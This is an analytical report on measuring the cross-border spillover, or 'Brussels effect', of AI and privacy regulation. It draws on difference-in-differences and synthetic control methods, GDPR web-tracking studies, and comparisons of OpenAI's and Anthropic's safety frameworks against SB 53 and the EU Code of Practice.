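Difference-in-differences usually gives all comparison units the same weight. Synthetic control instead chooses weights that make the comparison group match the treated unit as closely as possible before the rule. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, show that its bias is

−(w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + … + wₙσₙ),

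where wᵢ is the weight on unit i and σᵢ is the spillover on it. A spillover on a unit with no weight does no damage, while a spillover on a unit with most of the weight can ruin the estimate.

Suppose North has ten comparison countries, and only one of them, East, uses the same developers as North. North's rule prevents 12 incidents in North and 12 in East. With equal weights, the average spillover is −1.2 and the estimated effect is −10.8, close to the true −12. If synthetic control puts 70 percent of the weight on East, the weighted average spillover is −8.4 and the estimate is only −3.6.

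Synthetic control selects comparison units whose past resembles the treated unit's. Countries may resemble each other because they share companies, customers and trade, and spillovers often travel through those same links. Cao and Dowd warn that the method may therefore favor the units that cause the bias. In an evaluation of the AI Act, the country whose past incidents best match the EU's could easily be one with the same developers and similar customers.

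Cao and Dowd found spillovers in a classic study of Californian tobacco policy. In 1989 California raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, and the original study compared the state's cigarette sales with those of a "synthetic California" built from other states, with a heavy weight on Nevada. Cao and Dowd found that the tax raised Nevada's sales in the first two years, probably because Californians bought cigarettes there. This made the tax look more effective than it was. After correcting for spillovers, they found smaller effects in each of the first four years, and the effects in 1989 and 1990 were no longer clearly different from zero.

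If every comparison country receives the same spillover, the choice of weights makes no difference, because the weights add up to one and the method always subtracts the full spillover. The spillovers would be equal if one developer served all the countries in the same way and the safeguard worked equally well in each. Cao and Dowd's correction also fails in that case, because it needs some units that the spillover doesn't reach or reaches differently.

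### Spillovers among the treated

The companies or places that a rule binds can also affect one another. A developer may accept a slower release more readily if the law slows its competitors too, and it can learn from the incidents they have to disclose. Butts splits a difference-in-differences estimate into three parts:

direct effect + spillover among treated units − spillover on comparison units.

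Suppose a rule would prevent four incidents a year at a developer if it bound only that developer. If it binds all the large developers, they learn from each other's reports and each prevents two more. Developers outside the rule also read the reports and prevent three each. Comparing the two groups then gives an estimate of −4 − 2 + 3 = −3 incidents per developer. This matches neither the six incidents the rule prevented at each developer it bound nor the four it would have prevented at a developer bound alone.

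*Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference* (2025) likewise identifies two sources of bias when researchers ignore interference. In its setting, the bias vanishes if other units' treatment does not affect how the comparison units' outcomes change.

The effect an evaluator should estimate depends on who is asking. Butts distinguishes the total effect, which compares the whole policy with no policy anywhere, from the switching effect, which is the change when one more unit adopts the policy and all others stay as they are. Brazil's congress might ask what its people would gain from a copy of the AI Act, given that the EU already has the Act. If developers already apply the EU's safeguards in Brazil, the answer may be close to nothing, and a comparison of Brazil with the EU would correctly find almost no difference. But if the EU's parliament asked what would happen if it repealed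 the Act, the same near-zero estimate would be very misleading, because repeal could remove the safeguards in both places.

### Shared safeguards and shared harms

Contamination can affect developers' practices or the outcomes for people. It affects practices if a developer uses the same safeguards in both countries, and outcomes if causing or preventing a harm in one country affects people in the other.

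A rule can prevent incidents in another country even when developers don't change their practice there. Suppose a developer complies with an EU rule by blocking its agents from breaking into computers, but only for customers in the EU. Its practice in Brazil is unchanged. But if an agent run from Paris would otherwise have attacked a hospital in São Paulo, the block prevents an incident in Brazil. An evaluator who counts incidents by the victim's country will then underestimate the rule's effect.

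We can't tell from a count of incidents alone which kind of contamination occurred. Aronow and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a voting experiment. Canvassers visited homes with two voters. In some homes they urged whoever opened the door to vote, and in others to recycle. Comparing turnout among the residents who hadn't answered the door showed whether the appeal to vote had spread within the household. By itself, the comparison couldn't show whether it had spread through the first person's intention to vote or in some other way.

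Evaluators could remove some outcome contamination by recording where an attack started as well as where it did damage. In the example, they would count the attack that never happened as a success for the EU. But investigators often don't know who ran the agent or from where, and recording the origin doesn't help if attackers respond to the rule by opening accounts in another country.

Counting harms by country makes little sense for the gravest harms. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic, people would die in countries with strict rules and in countries with none. Evaluators therefore have to study practices, such as whether developers test for dangerous abilities before release. This avoids contaminated outcomes, but developers are also most likely to share practices such as testing across countries. Even if evaluators found that developers run more tests, they still wouldn't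 know whether fewer people come to harm.

### The developer as the treated unit

One response is to use the developer, rather than the country, as the unit of analysis. The AI Act binds providers, and a frontier developer usually trains and tests one model for all its customers. OpenAI would then be one treated unit and Anthropic another, each including its services in both France and Brazil.

Vazquez-Bare's analysis of randomized trials supports this view. When a trial treats either everyone in a group or nobody in it, researchers can only estimate the effect of treating the whole group compared with treating none of it. Comparing people within a group reveals nothing about the treatment, because either all of them received it or none did. A developer with one worldwide practice resembles such a group, so researchers have to compare it with other developers.

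This removes one source of contamination. If OpenAI extends a European safeguard to Brazil, the benefit in Brazil counts as part of the rule's effect on OpenAI, and the evaluator no longer subtracts it. Mealli and Viviens show that spillovers within the treated group do not bias the estimate as long as none reach the comparison group. But spillovers between developers remain, for instance when a developer outside the rule copies one that must comply.

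The price is a much smaller sample. Suppose a researcher has data on eight developers in 150 countries, or 1,200 rows. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations these rows are worth:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of developers, m is the number of countries, and ρ measures how similar one developer's results are across countries, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 1, the 1,200 rows contain only as much information as eight independent observations. That number rises to about nine if ρ is 0.9 and about 16 if ρ is 0.5. Treating the rows as independent will therefore make the reported uncertainty far too small.

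With so few developers, even a perfect result may not be convincing. Suppose the rule binds seven of the eight developers, and the eighth has the worst safety record. If the rule made no difference and each developer was equally likely to come last, this would still happen one time in eight, or 12.5 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent. With six developers under the rule and two outside it, the chance that those two would have the worst records is one in 28, or 3.6 percent. That meets the threshold, but the result would miss it if even one developer under the rule had a worse record than one of those two. These calculations also assume that the developers bound by the rule are chosen at random, and laws don't choose them that way.

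The researcher also needs a different comparison group, because OpenAI's Brazilian customers no longer qualify. The new group has to be a developer that the Act does not reach because it offers no general-purpose model in the EU. Such a company will probably be smaller than OpenAI or concentrate on its home market, so there is less reason to expect that its incidents would have followed the same trend.

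Where a practice is divisible, a researcher can compare what the same developer does in two places instead of comparing different developers. This holds the company's size, skill and culture constant, and could work for a feature that a company switches off only in Europe. The researcher should still count decisions rather than countries, because a developer that delays a model in all 27 EU member states has usually made one decision.

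## What studies of European privacy law found

The duties on frontier developers are too new to show how much of their effect reaches people outside a rule's territory, but European privacy law has a longer record. The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The GDPR restricts what organisations may do with personal data, and websites usually need visitors' consent before letting advertising companies track them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

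The GDPR is also the best-measured case of contamination. Thousands of websites faced the same deadline, and a researcher can load any of them and count its trackers, the outside companies that a page contacts to follow visitors around the web. By loading the same page from computers in Berlin and São Paulo, the researcher can see whether a company treats people covered by the law differently from everyone else.

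Researchers have had trouble finding a comparison group for the GDPR. Johnson (2022) reviews their attempts in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and explains why. The law covers 31 European countries at once, so any other shock to Europe after May 2018 could be mistaken for an effect of the law. It also binds foreign companies that serve Europeans, such as a Canadian online shop that ships to the EU, and some international companies extended their new privacy practices to all their customers. Most researchers who used difference-in-differences chose a comparison group outside the EU anyway.

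### Three estimates of one fall in web traffic

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, tried several comparison groups on the same data from Adobe Analytics, a service that websites install to count visits and sales. Each of their 1,084 units was a dashboard, which shows a company's figures for one or more of its sites. Adobe might not record visitors who refuse consent, so a fall in recorded pageviews can mean that people visited less or that Adobe recorded less of their activity.

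The first comparison group was the same dashboards a year earlier. Nobody was enforcing the GDPR in 2017, so this group should be free of spillovers, and it covers the same time of year. Compared with this group, recorded pageviews by EU users fell by 11.7 percent. But this method also counts the effects of anything else that changed between 2017 and 2018 as effects of the GDPR.

The second group was the North American users of the same dashboards in 2018, and comparing EU users with them gave a fall of 8.1 percent. This comparison removes any shock that hit both continents, but it doesn't account for differences between European and North American summers. In 2017, EU pageviews also fell by about 3.5 percent relative to North American ones after the same week in May.

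A triple difference removes that seasonal gap as well. It takes the change in the EU relative to 2017 and subtracts the same change in North America, which gave a fall of 5.4 percent. In the online appendix, Goldberg and colleagues report the changes in natural logarithms, where a change of −0.05 is roughly a 5 percent fall:

−0.124 − (−0.067) = −0.057.

(They report −0.056, from a slightly different sample.) Traffic fell by 0.067 in North America, over half the EU's fall of 0.124. If the GDPR caused all of the North American fall, the pass-through share s is 0.067/0.124, or 0.54. If something else reduced traffic on both continents by 0.067, s is zero. The table shows these two cases and two others that fit the data equally well.

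| Change both continents would have seen anyway | GDPR's effect in the EU | Spillover on North America | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.030 | −0.154 | −0.097 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −0.124 | −0.067 | 0.54 |
| −0.030 | −0.094 | −0.037 | 0.39 |
| −0.067 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 |

The triple difference is the same in every row, so we cannot use it to tell which row is true. The previous-year comparison is right only in the second row, where nothing else changed, and the triple difference only in the last, where there was no spillover. The North American figure is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.024, so even if the GDPR caused the whole fall, s could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

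Goldberg and colleagues prefer the estimate that uses the previous year as the comparison, and take the lower estimates from the North American comparisons as evidence of spillovers. Their revenue figures don't fit that explanation well. Recorded revenue from EU users fell by 13.3 percent with the previous year as the comparison, 5.6 percent with the plain North American comparison and 13.9 percent in the triple difference, which also uses North America. They write in the appendix that both North American comparisons give smaller estimates, but for revenue only the plain one does.

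The 5.6 percent figure probably reflects seasonal variation. In 2017, EU revenue rose by about 10 percent relative to North American revenue after the same week in May, which the plain comparison does not adjust for. North American revenue changed by +0.028 relative to 2017 (standard error 0.040), which shows no sign of a fall, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small one.

Another result in the appendix shows that a lower estimate need not mean contamination. Goldberg and colleagues built a synthetic control entirely from 2017 dashboards, which the GDPR's enforcement could not have affected. With this control, the estimated fall in pageviews was 8.7 percent, close to the 8.1 percent from the plain North American comparison. Reweighting an uncontaminated group therefore lowered the estimate almost as much as switching to a group that may be contaminated.

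Some of the fall in North America could also be a direct legal effect of the GDPR, which binds a company based in the EU for all its visitors, wherever they live. An American on a French shop's website therefore belongs in the treated group, but a comparison by users' location counts that person as untreated. Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior*, avoid this mistake. They split each website's audience into EU and non-EU users, which produced 9,683 pairs of a site and a user group. Their comparison group contains only the 1,701 pairs with a non-EU site and non-EU users.

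### What websites did outside the EU

Pageviews depend on what people choose to do, so they show only indirectly whether companies changed their practices worldwide. Examining the websites is more direct. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted the third parties, such as advertising networks and video hosts, that each page contacted as it loaded, and compared the counts after the deadline with each group's earlier trend.

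Websites with EU audiences cut these contacts by 8.1 percent, and websites with other audiences cut them by 2.4 percent. The number of third parties that set cookies, small files that let a tracker recognise a browser later, fell by 12.8 percent on websites with EU audiences and by 5.5 percent on the others. If the GDPR caused all of these changes, s is 0.30 for contacts and 0.43 for cookies.

Peukert and colleagues checked whether websites make such changes every May. When they pretended that the law had started in May 2017, they found changes of only +0.7 and −0.2 percent. They had sorted sites by country-specific web addresses, a rough guide to who visits them. But they got similar results when they compared sites that only Germans in a panel of internet users had visited with sites that only Americans in the panel had visited.

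The computers loading the pages were all in California, so these data couldn't show whether a website treated a visitor from Paris differently. For 775 sites, Peukert and colleagues also had data from users in the EU and the United States. Contacts with third parties fell by 16.7 percent for EU users and by 16.6 percent for American users, so s would be about 0.99. The user data included only one month before the deadline, but they suggest that websites made nearly the same cuts for both groups.

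American news websites behaved very differently. In *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) repeatedly visited 909 European and American news and media sites between April 2018 and November 2019, each time from a French and an American internet address at once. Of the 445 American sites, 45 blocked European visitors altogether and 110 stopped tracking them, but none stopped tracking American visitors. Of the American sites that let European visitors refuse tracking, only 12 percent let American visitors refuse it too.

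The cost comparison for worldwide practices predicts this. Johnson cites research finding that advertising prices doubled when a website could supply an identifier that followed the user across sites. A site therefore loses more revenue the more visitors it stops tracking. On average, about 4 percent of the American sites' visitors came from the EU. Extending the European practice to everyone would have put advertising revenue from the other 96 percent at risk and saved only the cost of a second version of the page.

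The next table compares the results under the assumption that the GDPR caused the whole change outside the EU group, which may not be true in any of these cases.

| Measure | EU group | Outside it | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pageviews (Goldberg and colleagues) | −0.124 | −0.067 | 0.54 |
| Recorded revenue (Goldberg and colleagues) | −0.142 | +0.028 | −0.20 |
| Third parties contacted, by the site's audience (Peukert and colleagues) | −8.1% | −2.4% | 0.30 |
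| Third parties setting cookies, by the site's audience (Peukert and colleagues) | −12.8% | −5.5% | 0.43 |
| Third parties contacted, by the user's location (Peukert and colleagues) | −16.7% | −16.6% | 0.99 |
| American news sites offering a way to refuse tracking, per 100 that offered it to Europeans (Lefrere and colleagues) | 100 | 12 | 0.12 |

The values of s for the GDPR run from slightly below zero to almost one, and they differ by outcome, type of website and whether the researchers sorted sites or users. The last row is the most direct measure of a company's choice, because it shows how the same site treated two visitors at the same moment, and almost no American sites had offered visitors a choice about consent before the GDPR. It also casts some doubt on the 0.54 for pageviews. If few American companies asked Americans for consent, Adobe should have lost few American records. But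 news sites depend heavily on advertising, and the companies in Adobe's data may have behaved differently.

Lefrere and colleagues also tested whether contamination was hiding an effect on readers. They first compared all the European sites with all the American sites and found that the GDPR had reduced pageviews per user by 0.093 a day, from an average of about two. When they moved American sites with more than 10 percent European visitors into the treated group, the estimated fall grew to 0.119. Contamination would produce such a difference, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. They found no clear effect on the amount of news the sites published under any of their definitions of the treated group.

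### The view from January 2025

The studies discussed so far cover nothing after 2019. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded 525 globally popular websites from computers in ten countries in January 2025. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere made an average of 4.8 tracker connections each when loaded from Germany and Spain, 50.5 percent fewer than the average of 9.7 from the other eight countries. Germany had the fewest, at 4.2, and California the most, at 11.7.

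If websites treated everyone alike, these numbers would be the same, so by 2025 practice was far from uniform. But the gap doesn't tell us how much the GDPR helped people elsewhere. Suppose that, without EU law, everyone would have met B connections per site. Then

s = (B − 9.7)/(B − 4.8).

If B is 9.7, the law spared outsiders no connections and s is zero. If B is 14.6, the law spared outsiders half as many connections as it spared Europeans, and s is 0.5. Nobody can calculate B from this study because it has no measurements from before May 2018. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only a correlation between a country's law and its tracking. Advertising markets also differ, so websites might contact more trackers for a Californian than for a German even if neither place had a privacy law.

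The size of the gap also depends on how visitors respond to cookie banners, the notices that tell them about tracking or ask them to accept it. The computers in the main test never clicked on a banner, and EU law treats ignoring a banner as refusing. On a smaller sample of 36 sites, a German visitor who ignored the banner met 48.5 percent fewer trackers than one who accepted. A German visitor who always accepts would therefore meet about twice as many trackers as in the main test, and would be much closer to the average elsewhere.

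The banners themselves had spread further. About 73 percent of the 420 sites showed one in Germany and in Spain, and 37 to 46 percent did in each of the other countries. If no site would have shown a banner without EU law, s for banners would be between 0.50 and 0.63. That range is probably too high, because other countries' privacy laws also require notice.

Yu and colleagues looked at where each site showed a banner. Of the sites, 119 (28 percent) showed one in all ten countries, and 97 showed none anywhere. Another 72 showed one in exactly two countries, which for 68 of these sites were Germany and Spain. The researchers conclude that EU law has a moderate Brussels effect but works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans and does little for anyone else.

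### Whether companies learned to split

It is tempting to read these studies in order and conclude that companies first complied worldwide and then learned to separate Europeans from everyone else. Some of the evidence supports this. Lefrere and colleagues saw third-party cookies fall shortly before the deadline on both European and American sites, for visitors from both places. About three months later the numbers began to recover, except that American sites kept setting far fewer cookies for Europeans than before. Peukert and colleagues found that websites with non-EU audiences were contacting as many third parties after four months as just before the deadline. (The number had been rising before the GDPR, so it may still have been lower than it would otherwise have been.)

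Miller and colleagues' estimates also fit. They found that the GDPR had reduced weekly visits to the websites it covered by 4.9 percent after three months and by 10.0 percent after 18 months. They think some of their comparison sites may have complied voluntarily at first and that this compliance faded. If the true effect was 10.0 percent all along and spillovers hid about half of it at three months, s was about 0.51 then and fell to zero by 18 months. That reading is extreme, because people may have taken time to change their habits, and further tests led Miller and colleagues to think that the spillovers were limited even at the start.

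But American news sites were already splitting in 2018, so they did not need years to learn how, and their responses changed little through November 2019. Splitting may have become easier for other companies since then, because they can buy it as a service. In the 2025 crawl, 23.6 percent of visits to the shared sites involved a connection to an address for the geolocation service of OneTrust, which sells tools for managing consent.

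The pass-through share can fall even if no company changes what it does outside the EU, because it is a ratio that shrinks when Europeans gain more protection and others gain nothing further. Early enforcement was weak. According to Johnson, regulators did not fine websites and their technology suppliers over tracking until the end of 2020. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) finds that options to reject tracking spread in phases, possibly in response to a French ruling against Google's banner in December 2021 and Google's announcement of a new design in April 2022. Even among the most recent banners, only 42 percent in France and 38 percent in Germany let users reject tracking. Many websites in the treated group were therefore barely affected by the law in 2018.

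Suppose the GDPR at first reduced tracking by four connections per site in the EU and by two elsewhere. If regulators then forced European websites to remove another four per site, s, the reduction elsewhere divided by the reduction in the EU, would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, even though tracking elsewhere had not changed. A researcher who saw the gap between Europe and the rest of the world grow might wrongly conclude that companies had withdrawn protections abroad.

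The studies disagree at least partly because they measured different outcomes, and results differ by outcome even within the 2025 crawl. Many sites showed banners outside Europe, but ignoring the banner in California reduced trackers by only 21 percent compared with accepting, less than half the reduction in Germany. The Brussels effect therefore looks stronger when measured by banners than by trackers.

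The evidence for a change over time is weaker, since no study measured the same sites in the same way from before the GDPR until 2025. Most likely, many websites cut tracking for everyone around the deadline, when they were unsure what regulators would do, and those that found this expensive soon limited the cuts to Europeans. If so, a study of the first few months will find more contamination than a later one.

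Copying a law also had a limited effect. Brazil modelled its privacy law on the GDPR and requires consent before tracking, a clear de jure Brussels effect. But its regulator has concentrated on matters such as data breaches, and in the 2025 crawl popular sites used far fewer banners there than in Germany or Spain. An evaluator should therefore check whether a copied law is enforced before ruling out that country as a comparison.

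### What carries over to AI models

The values of s for tracking are probably too low for much of what frontier developers do. A website decides which trackers to load each time someone opens a page, so it can easily run a different version outside Europe, and it has a reason to because tracking earns money on every visitor. Dangerous-capability tests apply to the one set of weights that everybody uses, so the American news sites' 0.12 is a poor guide to them.

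The evidence from European privacy law may be a better guide to safeguards that a developer can switch on for each user, such as staff review of suspicious conversations. Cookie banners suggest that a developer might show a safety notice worldwide but provide the expensive protection that should accompany it only where a regulator checks.

Averages are also less informative for AI. With hundreds of websites, s can take a middling value because some companies apply a practice everywhere and others only in Europe, and one company's decision hardly changes it. If four AI developers of equal size each serve the whole world, each one's decision whether to extend a safeguard worldwide changes s by 0.25. A single company's change of policy could make one year's estimate badly wrong the next.

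Goldberg and colleagues used the previous year as a comparison group free of spillovers, but this method works poorly for AI. Web traffic in 2017 was a reasonable stand-in for web traffic in 2018, but frontier models change too much in a year for the previous year's incidents to serve as a baseline.

The dates of compliance will also be less clear for AI laws. Websites can change quickly, and Goldberg and colleagues cite research showing that most waited for the GDPR's enforcement deadline. Even so, when they left out the four weeks before and after the deadline, their estimate of the fall in pageviews grew from 11.7 to 16.0 percent, possibly because some sites complied late. Developers that have to change how they train or test a model will need to start much earlier than websites did.

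The most useful method to borrow is visiting the same service from two places. Researchers can send identical requests to a chatbot from Berlin and São Paulo and compare the answers, warnings and available features. They can't observe a developer's internal tests this way. They also need to start before a rule changes the service. Otherwise they will lack a baseline, as Yu and colleagues did.

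## What developers' published safety frameworks show

A developer's safety framework sets out the dangers the developer tests for and the results that would stop a release. Outsiders can read the framework, though they can't observe the internal tests. The important detail for a comparison between countries is whether the framework describes one procedure for all users or a separate one for Europe.

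OpenAI and Anthropic provide the best evidence, because each has written a single document to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The two differ enough that a reader can often tell which one a clause came from.

### OpenAI's framework, clause by clause

OpenAI published its framework on 28 May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the Commission could impose fines. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applies parts of that policy to specific legal duties.

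OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has two legal functions. In California, it is the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. In the EU, it is the public summary of the fuller framework that signatories of the Code must give to the AI Office.

California regulates "catastrophic" risks and the EU regulates "systemic" ones, but OpenAI uses "systemic" for both. Its public summary for Europe defines the term to include any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses in a single incident. Those numbers come from California's SB 53, which also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no such numbers, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for "severe harm", at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of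 billions of dollars in damage.

The risk categories come mostly from the Code, which lists four: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, and harmful manipulation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the Code's definitions in a template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). OpenAI's definitions of the cyber and weapons risks are nearly identical to the template's. OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the two laws in one sentence. The first half, about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, follows the Code. The second half uses SB 53's language to cover autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

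The harmful manipulation category, which OpenAI illustrates with influence operations and election interference, comes only from the EU's Code. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies, shows that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework omits it too. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the framework's first version, in December 2023, but dropped it in April 2025. The Code therefore seems to have brought a version of this risk back into OpenAI's written commitments a year after the company removed it.

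The new commitment on manipulation is thin, however. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, which gets only a paragraph calling the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of those risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before it. But monitoring is easier to vary by country than tests of a shared model, and OpenAI doesn't state in its framework whether it watches accounts in Brazil as closely as those in Germany. If the same paragraph covers every OpenAI user but adds no new protection, s is one for the text, but the rule's effect on safety is close to zero.

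The table traces seven elements of the framework.

| Element of OpenAI's framework | Its 2025 voluntary policy | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | As a research topic | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |
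| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | No | Yes | No |
| Six-monthly review of the report on each leading model | No | No | Yes |

Six of the seven elements match the Code, but OpenAI's own policy already covered four of those six at least in part. Only the other two, manipulation and the six-monthly review, have no other obvious origin. An evaluator who attributed all six matches to the Code could therefore overstate its effect.

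### Clauses that apply only in Europe

A few of OpenAI's promises are limited to the EU. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it will write a plan to correct this. It makes no equivalent promise about SB 53.

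OpenAI's promise to update reports depends on the model, regardless of where its users live. When OpenAI offers the same model in France and Brazil, an update prompted by the EU also describes the model Brazilians use. The promise's regional limit therefore matters mainly for models that OpenAI does not offer in the EU. The six-monthly review has no regional limit, although one of its exceptions cites an appendix to the Code. In that review, OpenAI promises only to decide whether its report needs an update, whereas METR's template calls for a new full risk assessment every six months, with some exceptions.

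Section 6 of OpenAI's framework divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

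This split determines which company a regulator can pursue, but it doesn't show that separate teams run separate tests. The rest of the framework describes one process for assessing risk and one security programme. Under OpenAI's general plan for responding to AI safety incidents, staff investigate an incident and then work out which laws require a report and by when. This fits the earlier cost comparison, in which a company shares the expensive monitoring across countries and handles the cheap paperwork separately for each.

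Section 6 makes neither company answerable for users in Brazil, but those users may still benefit from how the two laws interact. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI's includes promises that come from the EU. If OpenAI abandoned its six-monthly reviews, California could argue that it had broken Californian law. A court might not agree, since SB 53 itself doesn't require those reviews, but the possibility gives companies a good reason to word their frameworks cautiously. For instance, OpenAI writes that it "may" consult outside experts, which would be accurate even if it never consulted any.

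### What Anthropic added in 2026

Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the framework listed cyber offence, the four kinds of weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control. An Anthropic page updated on 23 July 2026 gave the same list plus harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its new model Claude Opus 5, published the next day, named both SB 53 and the EU Code as rules that the framework serves. The card also identifies an Irish subsidiary as the provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area.

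The Code is by far the most likely reason for the addition of manipulation. Anthropic's own priorities don't explain it, because the July version of its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for manipulation. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four catastrophic risks in a law Anthropic proposed in 2026, and manipulation is not among them. California's SB 53, which New York largely followed, doesn't explain the addition either.

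Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, and the AI Act's duties applied from that August, but the December list did not include manipulation. Anthropic may have written the first version of its framework for California's deadline of 1 January and expanded it before the EU could impose fines. In that case, an evaluator who dated the EU rule's effect from August 2025 would have missed the effect for months. Alternatively, the framework may have covered manipulation from the start, and the December announcement, which was only a summary, left it out.

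Even if the category was new, the Code may simply have given a legal name to something Anthropic already did. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own. A version without safeguards fell well short, and the finished model refused. The system card calls this test "updated", so an earlier version existed, and it presents the results as part of Anthropic's work on AI agents, without mentioning the EU.

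### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI had wanted the two legal regimes to overlap even more. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

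Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that a state could not carry out tests involving sensitive national security information. The letter is good evidence that OpenAI saw a large overlap between the rules and didn't want to do the same work twice, but weaker evidence that it meant to apply European standards everywhere. The company was also trying to avoid state regulation, and the federal route might have been less demanding.

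SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, gives no such credit for signing the Code. If it did, OpenAI could have met California's requirements by signing a European document, and researchers comparing California with the EU would have had almost no difference in rules to study.

### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said Meta would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of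 Practice* (2025).

xAI accepted the same safety chapter as OpenAI and declined only the chapters that matter for other outcomes, so a study of safety should not treat it as half-committed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Meta's framework of July 2025, which sorts models into three levels of risk. Meta would stop development of a model at the highest level. SB 53 has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, so we can infer little about the EU's influence from the fact that Meta has one.

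Google's case is more informative. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its voluntary Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code appeared. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it put the risk in its main safety policy instead of a separate compliance document. The Code could have prompted this, but Google DeepMind had also done its own research on manipulation and said the change built on that work.

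Companies had reasons other than caution to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Code's safety chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signature does not prove that a company complies.

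### The voluntary policies came first

The companies had similar policies before the laws existed, which is the main objection to reading these documents as a Brussels effect. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the AI Act and two years before California passed SB 53. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024. An assessment included with *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes Anthropic's policy as a likely catalyst for the others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, these companies and several more promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

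Both companies now describe their legal documents as continuations of this work. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that much of its compliance framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) makes a similar point to European readers. The dates support both companies, though companies like to present themselves as having acted before anyone forced them to.

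The companies also had some influence on Brussels. The Code's drafters could draw on existing company policies, and its safety chapter requires much of what those policies already promised. (One of its vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had forecast the Brussels effect with Siegmann in 2022.) So when OpenAI's framework matches the Code, the reason may be that the drafters adopted what the industry was already doing.

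If this objection is right, developers' practice is the same worldwide, but that doesn't contaminate the comparison. Suppose a developer tested every model for help with biological weapons in 2023 and would have kept doing so without any law. The tests protect people in Paris and São Paulo equally, but the AI Act has no effect on testing in either place, so comparing the two would give a correct estimate of zero. To establish a Brussels effect, an evaluator therefore needs evidence that the practice changed because of the rule, as well as evidence that it is the same everywhere.

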